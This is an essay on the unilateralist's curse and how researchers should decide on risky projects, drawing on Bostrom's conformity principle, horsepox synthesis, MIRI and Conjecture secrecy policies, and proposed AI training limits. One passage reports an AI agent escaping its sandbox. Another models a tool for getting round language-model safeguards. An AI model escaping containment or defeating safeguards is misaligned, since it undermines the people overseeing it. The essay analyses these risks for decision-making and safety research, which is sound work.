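Some risky projects have been out of reach for most people because they needed a skilled team. AI agents could change that. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. On its original chart, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version shows some abilities still improving exponentially, with models stronger at coding than at tasks that need judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills used in AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

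Everyday research is messier than METR's test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Agents are therefore most likely to increase the number of actors able to do a project when the work is mainly programming and success is easy to check, such as turning a published method into a working tool. They help less with a project that needs a huge amount of computing power.

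If agents enabled twenty people instead of five to carry out an initiative worth −1, the chance that somebody did so would rise from 58% to 97% with independent errors, and from 41% to 65% with a correlation of 0.5 between errors. Agents could also reduce the danger by helping people judge their projects better. If agents halved everyone's errors, the chance for twenty people with independent errors would be 37%, lower than the 58% for five people without their help.

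So far, AI agents seem to be improving people's ability to act more than their judgement about whether to act. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful, as Newsroom America reports, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the newest models' test designs as borderline acceptable, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. Neither task measures whether a model can tell that a project is too dangerous. If twenty people ask the same model for advice, they may all repeat its mistakes.

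One person's restraint is also less effective in a larger group. If one of five independent people decides never to act, the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead falls from 58% to 50%. With twenty people, the chance falls only from 97% to 96%.

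## Does the curse justify deferring to colleagues?

One researcher's restraint achieves little if everyone else still acts on their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that would work if everybody followed it. Under their principle of conformity, each person acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce their likelihood of carrying out (or blocking) an initiative alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". A policy lifts the curse if, judged in advance, it would remove any excess or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise cause, provided everyone followed it.

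The principle sets a target that people can meet by sharing their evidence, changing their beliefs, or keeping their beliefs and letting the group decide. Despite its name, it doesn't require them to agree with the majority.

### Three ways to conform

Suppose again that five teams can each publish a way to disable a model's safeguards. One team estimates that publishing is worth 1.5 units, and the other four each estimate −0.5.

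The teams could start by exchanging data and reasons. This might resolve the disagreement, for example if the optimistic team didn't know that the weakness can't be patched. But talking takes time, the teams may not know about each other, and the details they need to discuss may be the dangerous information. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same evidence.

The optimistic team could instead treat the other estimates as evidence. If all five estimates are equally reliable and the teams start from the bell-curve prior used earlier, the combined evidence gives publication an expected value of about −0.08, so the team should think it slightly harmful. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people can't disagree if they start with the same beliefs and all know each other's conclusions, but real colleagues seldom start with the same beliefs. A team that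 can't contact the others can still adjust its estimate by considering the decisive case, but that calculation is hard to do well.

The third way is to defer only in action, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". The optimistic team still believes that publication would do good and can keep arguing for it, but it accepts that it has lost the vote four to one.

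These methods can give different answers. If the optimistic team's estimate were 3 instead of 1.5, the combined evidence would slightly favor publication, but the vote would still be four to one against. A vote ignores how strong each team's evidence is, but it also prevents one wild overestimate from deciding the outcome.

### Choosing one person, voting, or imagining a vote

Bostrom and colleagues compare several rules for deferring to others in how one acts. Under the simplest, only the tallest of those able to act may do so, and they go ahead if they think the initiative is good. Any other way of picking one person in advance would work too. Under another rule, everyone able to act votes and follows the majority. If they can't vote, each person can imagine a vote and act only if they expect that most of the others would approve.

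The table compares these rules for five people, using the same range of initiatives and the same errors as before. Someone who always knew the true value would average 0.40.

| Rule | What it requires | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth +1 is lost | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts on a positive estimate | Nothing | 58% | almost never | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | Agreement on who that is | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
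| Anyone acts on an estimate above 1.13 | Knowing the group's size and how others decide | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | Finding everyone, voting and obeying | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| Imagined vote, perfect predictions | Knowing what the others think | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| Imagined vote, no knowledge of others' views | Nothing | 58% | almost never | 0.21 |

Letting the tallest member of the group decide removes the curse, because one person's errors are not biased towards or against acting. But this rule ignores what the other four know, so the group still makes many mistakes. It would also be hard to persuade anyone to adopt it.

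The imagined vote needs no communication, but it can fail completely. Someone with a positive estimate and no other information should expect most colleagues to have positive estimates too, since they are all assessing the same initiative. That person will imagine a vote in favor and go ahead, just as they would have without the rule. Even fairly good knowledge of colleagues' views may not be enough. If each of the five independently misjudges the majority's verdict 10% of the time, an initiative worth −1 still goes ahead 43% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues expect imagined votes to help somewhat if optimists realize that they are unusually optimistic. Asking people is much better where possible.

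Scientists have sometimes created a procedure for deciding jointly when they had none. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Although they could have acted alone, the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines and the research then resumed.

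### Would conformity have prevented progress?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might have been worse off if people had always followed their principle. Dissenters brought about much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. In a 2013 draft, they called it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth orbits the Sun.

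In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein argues that history counts strongly against the principle. His examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery.

Many of these dissenters weren't in the situation the model describes. The curse arises among people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it, whereas Tubman's opponents wanted to keep people enslaved. A commenter on Hornbein's essay makes a similar point about Galileo and the Church. Dissenters should be careful with this distinction, though, because it is easy to decide that one's opponents have bad motives. Semmelweis could try handwashing in one hospital and see whether fewer patients died. These examples are good reasons not to make a habit of obedience, but they are weaker evidence about irreversible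 actions that affect everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues offer three replies. One is that people are more likely to remember dissenters who were right. Suppose 100 people defy their peers, and 10 of them do great good while 90 do some harm. If later generations remember 8 of the successes and 4 of the failures, two thirds of the famous dissenters will have been right. But dissent could still have done good overall. If each success did 20 units of good and each failure did 1 unit of harm, the 100 dissenters did 110 units of good on balance.

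Their second reply is that people in the past conformed too much for other reasons, such as fear of the Church. The curse pushed against this and may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so Bostrom and colleagues think the curse may be a greater danger in science than ever before. Hornbein replies that dissenters still face lawsuits, lost funding and, in some places, prison. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people's instinct to conform may already be about strong enough to cancel the curse.

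If people already hold back by habit, adding the principle could undo its benefits. In the five-person model, the best threshold gives an average value of 0.33. Suppose people already act only if their estimate is above 1.1, and then raise that threshold by another 1.1 because they have read about the curse. The average falls to 0.22, hardly better than with no caution at all.

The third reply, which appears only in the 2013 draft, is that successful dissenters may have been lucky. Ten independent bets at even odds will all succeed only about once in a thousand tries, but ten bets that depend on the same fact, such as whether scientific progress is good for humanity, will all succeed half the time. A long record of successful dissent might therefore amount to one lucky bet. This is possible, but the same reply could be used to defend almost any advice that history seems to contradict, so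 it gives little positive reason to accept the principle.

The second reply is the most useful because its conclusion depends on the field. Telling people to conform will probably do harm if they are already afraid to disagree. Researchers have more reason to defer in a field where they get credit for publishing first and are seldom held responsible for any damage.

### Who should have a vote?

In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most other people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept quiet, but he might well have decided to leak if he had also included the American public or opponents of the war in other countries.

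Counting only the people able to act is practical because they are often easy to identify, but it leaves out those who would have to live with the result. If two of three laboratories want to release an altered insect and millions of people nearby object, a two-to-one vote is a poor justification for releasing it. Counting only those able to act can also bias the vote, because people who thought a technology dangerous may never have learned to use it. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone who is competent to judge, or everyone the decision would affect, but don't choose between them. They also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to act however the vote goes, since that person would influence the others without giving anything up.

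A wider vote is especially hard to hold when the decision is about a secret. Ellsberg couldn't ask the public whether to publish the documents without revealing at least some of their contents. A researcher with a dangerous method has the same problem, but can tell a few outsiders what the method does without explaining how it works.

The 2013 draft raises a related worry about power. If any boss in a criminal cartel can destroy it by leaving, society is better off when each boss acts on his own judgement, because teaching the bosses to conform would help the cartel survive. Similarly, if an AI company is hiding evidence that its model is dangerous, an employee who defers to colleagues may only be helping the company hide it.

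The principle lets that employee discount some colleagues' views, because it applies to people acting for the common good. Colleagues whose jobs or shares depend on silence aren't independent judges of whether the public should know. This is a reason to consult people outside the company, but the employee may be tempted to choose people who already agree, and almost anyone can find such a group. The employee should therefore decide whose judgement matters before finding out what those people think.

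### Rabbits, a hydrogen bomb and a virus

Many other people had brought rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin did, so his rabbits are a less clear warning against acting alone than they first seem. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, found more than 90 earlier records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing them. Most releases on the mainland had failed, probably because quolls and other native predators ate the rabbits.

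Austin's neighbours didn't object either. Cooke and Munday, writing for Rabbit-Free Australia, report that the local newspaper praised his shipment of animals and warned him to keep the hares under control. The hares died of heat stress within two weeks, but the rabbits multiplied, and Austin gave some to neighbours, who wanted them for sport. A majority vote would almost certainly have approved the release.

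*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) presents genetic evidence that supports the traditional view that this one release started the invasion. Rabbits now cost Australian farming more than A$200 million a year and affect 322 threatened species, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*. The main problem was a mistake that nearly everyone shared, so deferring to the neighbours wouldn't have helped. Earlier failures had made another release look safe, but many of the earlier animals were probably domestic rabbits, while Austin's shipment included wild ones better suited to the country.

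The *Progressive*'s staff knew more about the danger they were creating. They accepted that explaining the hydrogen bomb might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build one, but thought that ending nuclear secrecy would do more good. The US government got a court order against the article in 1979, and the magazine obeyed it for about six months. The government then dropped the case because a newspaper had printed a letter containing much of the same information. Deferring to the court delayed the article but couldn't protect a secret that other people could also work out.

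South Africa later gave up its nuclear weapons, and India said it had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998. We can't infer much about the article's effect from either event, since India might have built the bomb without it. Decades later, Bostrom and colleagues still thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publishing the article had been a mistake.

Scientists left a better record of their reasoning about horsepox. David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta bought about $100,000 worth of DNA fragments and had assembled an infectious horsepox virus by the summer of 2016, according to KPBS (2018). Tonix, an American company that wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but someone could use the same methods to make smallpox. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which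 one scientist in a hundred pursues research that everyone ought to leave alone.

The paper's history partly fits that description. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that two leading science journals rejected it before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. When an author can try several journals, one acceptance is enough for publication. But journals reject papers for many reasons, so the two rejections don't prove that the editors thought the paper was dangerous.

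Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, reply that they told the World Health Organization about their plans, obtained every institutional approval they needed and paid attention to Canadian law. They also asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. However, Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) points out that some European countries might have prohibited the work. If scientists defer only to national rules, the most permissive country decides for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues warned of this problem two years before the paper appeared.

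Better sharing of evidence might have prevented the project. The US Centers for Disease Control had a natural sample of horsepox, which Evans had tracked down in 2014. Seth Lederman, who runs Tonix, didn't know this, and told reporters that he wouldn't have been interested in making the virus if he had known he could get a natural one. Evans explained in WGBH's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety* (2018) that restrictions on the natural sample might have interfered with selling a vaccine, so Lederman might still have chosen the synthetic virus.

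Experts disagreed about how dangerous the result was. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the claimed benefits didn't justify the risk. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, thought the scientific case for the vaccine was weak and the business case weaker. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* described a smaller danger, because recreating smallpox would take great skill and further work that the horsepox paper didn't describe. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, noted that press coverage had spread the dangerous idea by explaining what the methods made possible.

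*Single Dose of Recombinant Chimeric Horsepox Virus (TNX-801) Vaccination Protects Macaques* reports that the vaccine has since protected macaques from lethal monkeypox. Koblentz's skepticism about the business case still looks reasonable, because *Recombinant chimeric horsepox virus (TNX-801) is attenuated relative to vaccinia virus strains* (Trefry, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) described the vaccine as preclinical eight years after the synthesis. The controversy doesn't seem to have created a lasting norm. Koblentz (2020) writes in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that almost nobody reacted when Tonix announced in 2020 that it had made another relative of smallpox.

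We can't use famous cases like these to estimate how often people act alone when they shouldn't, because writers chose them for having someone who acted, and people who hold back usually leave no record. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions stories of researchers who threw away their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published it. Nobody knows how many such researchers there were, or how many of them destroyed something useful.

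Lewis and colleagues also describe a case in which caution had a downside. In 2013, scientists who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no known antitoxin seemed to work. This limited the number of groups able to develop a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. To compare the downsides of caution and boldness fairly, someone would need to list decisions before knowing how they turned out, including projects that people quietly dropped.

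### Is research different?

Deference can harm a research field more than it harms a group making one decision. A field usually does better if people try different approaches, even when everyone agrees on which is best.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in 1990. To illustrate it, suppose ten researchers agree that approach A has up to a 60% chance of solving a problem and approach B has up to a 30% chance. Each person who joins an approach closes half the remaining gap to its maximum chance, so n people reach a share 1 − 0.5ⁿ of that maximum. If all ten choose A, the chance of a solution is 60%. If six choose A and four choose B, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, it rises to 71%. The tenth person on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but would add about six points as the first person on B.

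Those four researchers don't need to think their colleagues are wrong about B. Kitcher pointed out that a desire for credit can produce a similar division, because a researcher who joins a less crowded approach has a better chance of being the one who succeeds. A field where everyone deferred about what to work on would lose the benefit of this division.

Sharing results too quickly can also reduce the variety of methods researchers try. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, simulated scientists who were choosing between two methods and learning from each other's results. When everyone saw all the results, an unlucky early run could make the whole group abandon the better method. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree, but were more likely to choose correctly. In later simulations, other philosophers found that this happens mainly when it is hard to tell which method is better,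 so it isn't a general reason for researchers to avoid talking.

In 2011, Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks showed more broadly that a way of reasoning can be bad for a scientist working alone and good for a community, or the reverse. A stubborn researcher who ignores contrary evidence may waste a career on a bad idea, but a field with a few such people is less likely to give up on a good idea too soon. Armstrong similarly suggests that academia, like the courts and politics, can benefit from its members' biases.

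These models assume that a failed approach only wastes effort. In the example with ten researchers, the split raises the chance of a solution by 11 percentage points. If working on B also carried a 1% chance of a disaster 11 times as bad as a solution would be good, that advantage would disappear. The benefits of variety are therefore a strong reason to explore unpopular ideas, but a much weaker reason to release something that most informed colleagues think is dangerous.

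### Deferring about releases but not about ideas

Researchers can keep most of the benefits of independence if they form their own views and defer to colleagues only on whether to take steps that could do lasting harm to others. One commenter on Hornbein's essay recommends that people "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," and adds that those who feel pressure to agree will stop developing their own views, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. So a researcher who thinks a majority is wrong to vote against publishing should say so, even while accepting the vote.

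A researcher also has much more reason to defer to people who have examined the proposal than to a general impression that the field disapproves. The horsepox funder needed a fact that somebody else had, and Austin needed advice from someone who didn't share his neighbours' mistake. Neither could have got that by imagining his colleagues' opinions.

Deferring to a group is also different from giving each member a veto, which would stop too many good projects. If one colleague is worried, the researcher has good reason to pause and hear the argument. But if most of the others have heard it too and still want to go ahead, the curse gives the researcher no further reason to stop.

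## What should a researcher do with a promising but risky project?

Suppose a team wants to build an AI tool that finds ways around the safeguards on language models. The tool has a 10% chance of helping developers make those safeguards much stronger, which would do 100 units of good, and a 5% chance of helping criminals more than developers, which would do 100 units of harm. Otherwise it achieves nothing. The team could instead spend the year on a dependable project that would do 8 units of good.

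If the team releases the tool whatever happens, its expected value is 10 − 5 = 5, so the dependable project is better. But the team could review the tool first and discard it if it looks dangerous. If the review would notice the harm and stop the release with probability d, the tool is worth

10 − 5(1 − d)

This is more than 8 once d is above 60%.

### How good does the review have to be?

The threshold moves a good deal when the figures change.

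| Change to the example | Value with no review | Share of harms the review must catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60% |
| Harm is 10% likely instead of 5% | 0 | 80% |
| Harm costs 300 units instead of 100 | −5 | 87% |
| Harm costs 1,000 units | −40 | 96% |
| The dependable project is worth 9.5 | 5 | 90% |
| The review wrongly stops 10% of good results | 5 | 80% |
| The review wrongly stops 25% of good results | 5 | No review is enough |

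The last two rows include false alarms. If the review wrongly stops a share f of good results, the tool is worth 10(1 − f) − 5(1 − d). Once f is above 20%, the tool is worth less than 8 even if the review catches every harm. Reviewers who reject anything that sounds alarming therefore don't help with this project, however safe they make it.

The team won't know d or f. It could estimate them roughly by giving the reviewers some older, little-known results whose effects are now clear and counting how many they judge correctly. But if the tool might do 1,000 units of harm, the review would have to miss fewer than one harm in 25, and no team is likely to have enough old cases to establish that.

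### When no review is enough

Some harm happens before there is anything to release. The team's tool would be an AI agent that practises attacking other systems, and it might start attacking real ones. In a broadly similar case, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If more than 40% of the expected harm comes from doing the work, even a perfect review before release can't make the tool worth more than 8 units.

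A review also fails if the team decides to withhold the tool and somebody leaks it. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. Suppose the team's review is perfect but a leak would do as much harm as a release. The tool is then a better choice than the dependable project only if there is more than a 60% chance that nobody leaks it. That means telling at most nine people if each is 95% reliable, or 50 if each is 99% reliable.

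Reviewers are also unlikely to catch a harm that looks like a success to them. If everyone in a field trusts the same flawed safety test, five reviewers from that field will probably approve a method that passes the test.

### What the team can change

The team could redesign the project, for example by running the tool only against models whose developers can fix any weakness it finds. If this halved the chance of harm without reducing the benefit, the review would need to catch only 20% of the remaining harms for the project to match the dependable one. But if the redesign also lost a tenth of the benefit, the threshold would return to 60%. The redesign would then never be the best choice, because the dependable project would be better if the review caught less than 60% of harms, and the original tool would be better if it caught more.

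Stopping conditions are easier to agree on before the work starts than after people have spent months on the tool. The team might decide to stop if the tool defeats models that people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall those copies. It should also name someone outside the project who can enforce the condition. A strict condition will stop some good projects, but stopping early saves time as well as preventing harm. If the team could tell halfway through that the tool would achieve nothing, it could spend the rest of the year on the dependable project and gain 4 units. That would add 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 to the tool's expected value, bringing it to 8.4 even if the review never caught any harm.

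Consulting people helps most when they would notice different problems. Suppose one reviewer catches 40% of harms. Adding a second who also catches 40%, independently of the first, raises the total to 64%, which is enough to pass the threshold, but a second who misses all the same harms adds nothing. For this tool, a specialist in online fraud may be more useful than another alignment researcher. However, the team shouldn't give each reviewer a veto. If each would wrongly stop 10% of good results, two vetoes would stop 19%, and the tool would be worth only 6.3.

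80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* recommends dropping a project if, after discussion, a significant minority of informed people still expect it to do significant harm. Requiring the expected harm to be significant helps this rule avoid blocking good projects. Suppose two objectors out of five can stop a project. If any slightly negative estimate counts as an objection, the five people in the earlier model block 18% of projects worth +1, compared with 3% under a majority vote. If only people who expect at least half a unit of harm count, they block 4%. 80,000 Hours says some colleagues will always find a project unpromising, but that alone doesn't make them objectors.

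It also advises newcomers to find out why more experienced people aren't pursuing an approach. They may have tried it and failed, or seen a flaw that a newcomer would miss. The team could ask the safety staff at a few developers whether anyone has built such a tool and kept it private. Asking takes time. It also tells more people about the idea, so the team should describe what the tool would do but not how it would work.

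If the results still look risky at the end, the team can share them with the affected developers before publishing. This gets the safeguards fixed sooner, but fewer people will be able to check the work, and another group may waste a year repeating it.

The last option is to drop the tool. This gains 1.5 units if the review would catch 30% of harms, since the tool is then worth 6.5, but loses 1.5 if the review would catch 90%. Dropping the tool protects nobody if another team is about to release the same thing. A team that drops a tool should tell a few trusted people why, so that the next team to ask them can learn from the decision.

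### Advice for the wrong readers

80,000 Hours warns about accidental harm, but expects cautious people, who need the warnings least, to be the most likely to follow them. It also worries about discouraging valuable projects. It says the risks vary greatly between fields, and considers global health relatively safe because the field is large and established and people can often measure success. AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends. Someone who already has the skills and contacts to handle a delicate project may be the right person to take it on.

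Suppose bold researchers think the tool has a 1% chance of doing harm when the true figure is 5%, and they would release it without review. The tool is then worth 5 units to the world and the dependable project 8, so the world gains 3 units for each bold researcher who follows the advice and stops. Suppose also that cautious researchers think the chance is 5% when it is really 1%. Their tool is worth 9 units, so the world loses 1 unit for each of them who gives it up for the dependable project. In this example, the advice does more harm than good if it stops more than three cautious researchers for every bold one.

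Nobody knows the real ratio. But a researcher who has already worried a lot about a project's dangers probably shouldn't add another margin for safety. They would do better to write down the specific harm they fear, estimate its probability, and ask someone less cautious to check the estimate. A researcher who has never thought of a way the project could do harm should look for one before starting.

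### What happens when a whole organization keeps its research private

Some safety groups have rules for this, so researchers don't have to decide each case from scratch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, worked on basic theoretical questions about alignment. MIRI's *2018 update* announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

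MIRI explained the choice by comparing two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks how large a computer's rounding errors could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so sharing a safety idea like that would pose little danger. Probability theory can't recognize a picture of a cat by itself, but people used it to develop the machine learning that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of these its own ideas would resemble, and thought it might take many years to find out.

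It also had a reason unrelated to outsiders. Its researchers reported avoiding some lines of thought because they would first have to work out whether the ideas were dangerous. They said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy therefore let them discuss an idea internally and review its dangers only before publishing it. This is an advantage if they're right, but the only evidence is their own impression.

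MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting people, raising money and getting useful criticism would be harder, MIRI would do less to help other researchers, and keeping secrets would take work. Recruitment, at least, didn't collapse, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But MIRI's leaders came to think that their alignment research had failed, and by the time of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* the institute had turned to policy and public outreach.

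Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since the problems were hard enough that an open group could have failed too. But it meant that few outsiders could point out mistakes or reuse whatever worked. Outsiders also can't judge the policy's benefits, because they don't know what MIRI withheld or whether any of it was dangerous.

Conjecture's policy classifies each project as secret, private or public when it begins. A secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it, a private one can be shared within named groups, and a public one can be shared with anybody. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. A team can publish a private project only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company approve. Even showing interest in a published technique for training networks faster counts as a possible leak,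 because it could draw attention to the technique.

These rules guard against one optimist publishing alone, but they give every project member a veto, so they will sometimes keep good work private. They also cover only information that could speed up advanced AI, so they wouldn't stop a mistaken claim that a system is safe. Conjecture recognized that secrecy greatly hinders ordinary research, where most ideas are valuable mainly because they help other people think. When it published the policy, it hadn't yet confirmed who the outside reviewers would be, and it planned to write better guidelines for classifying projects after a trial of some months.

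Other organizations leave more to judgement. Anthropic has described weighing each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, with a formal review for difficult cases. Resolution similarly plans to check each result before publishing it. Reviewing each case should withhold fewer good papers than a default of secrecy, but it depends more on the reviewers being right.

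No group seems to have published how many results it withheld or how many releases it later regretted, so there is no good estimate of d for any of these policies. A group could start building one by recording each reviewer's prediction and checking it two years later, which would be a small burden compared with the secrecy.

### Can companies agree on a limit in advance?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a way for AI companies to decide together how far to train their models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for its models' perplexity before the later training that turns them into assistants. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity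 and other measurements. Developers wouldn't pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Four days later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning,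 the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company could use that training to make a model more capable without getting any closer to the limit.

Comparing companies is also hard. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average errors per token are 1 and 0.8. A lower limit of 0.9 would stop only the second company. Measuring the error per character would fix this particular problem.

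In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as the best scores did overall, so a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure that the most advanced private models follow the same pattern, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

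A common limit works like a stopping condition for the whole industry. If every company joins, it could keep the most optimistic one from setting the pace for the rest. But as Constantin notes, OpenAI's post didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. If each company decides for itself whether it has reached the milestone, the most optimistic one will still go first.
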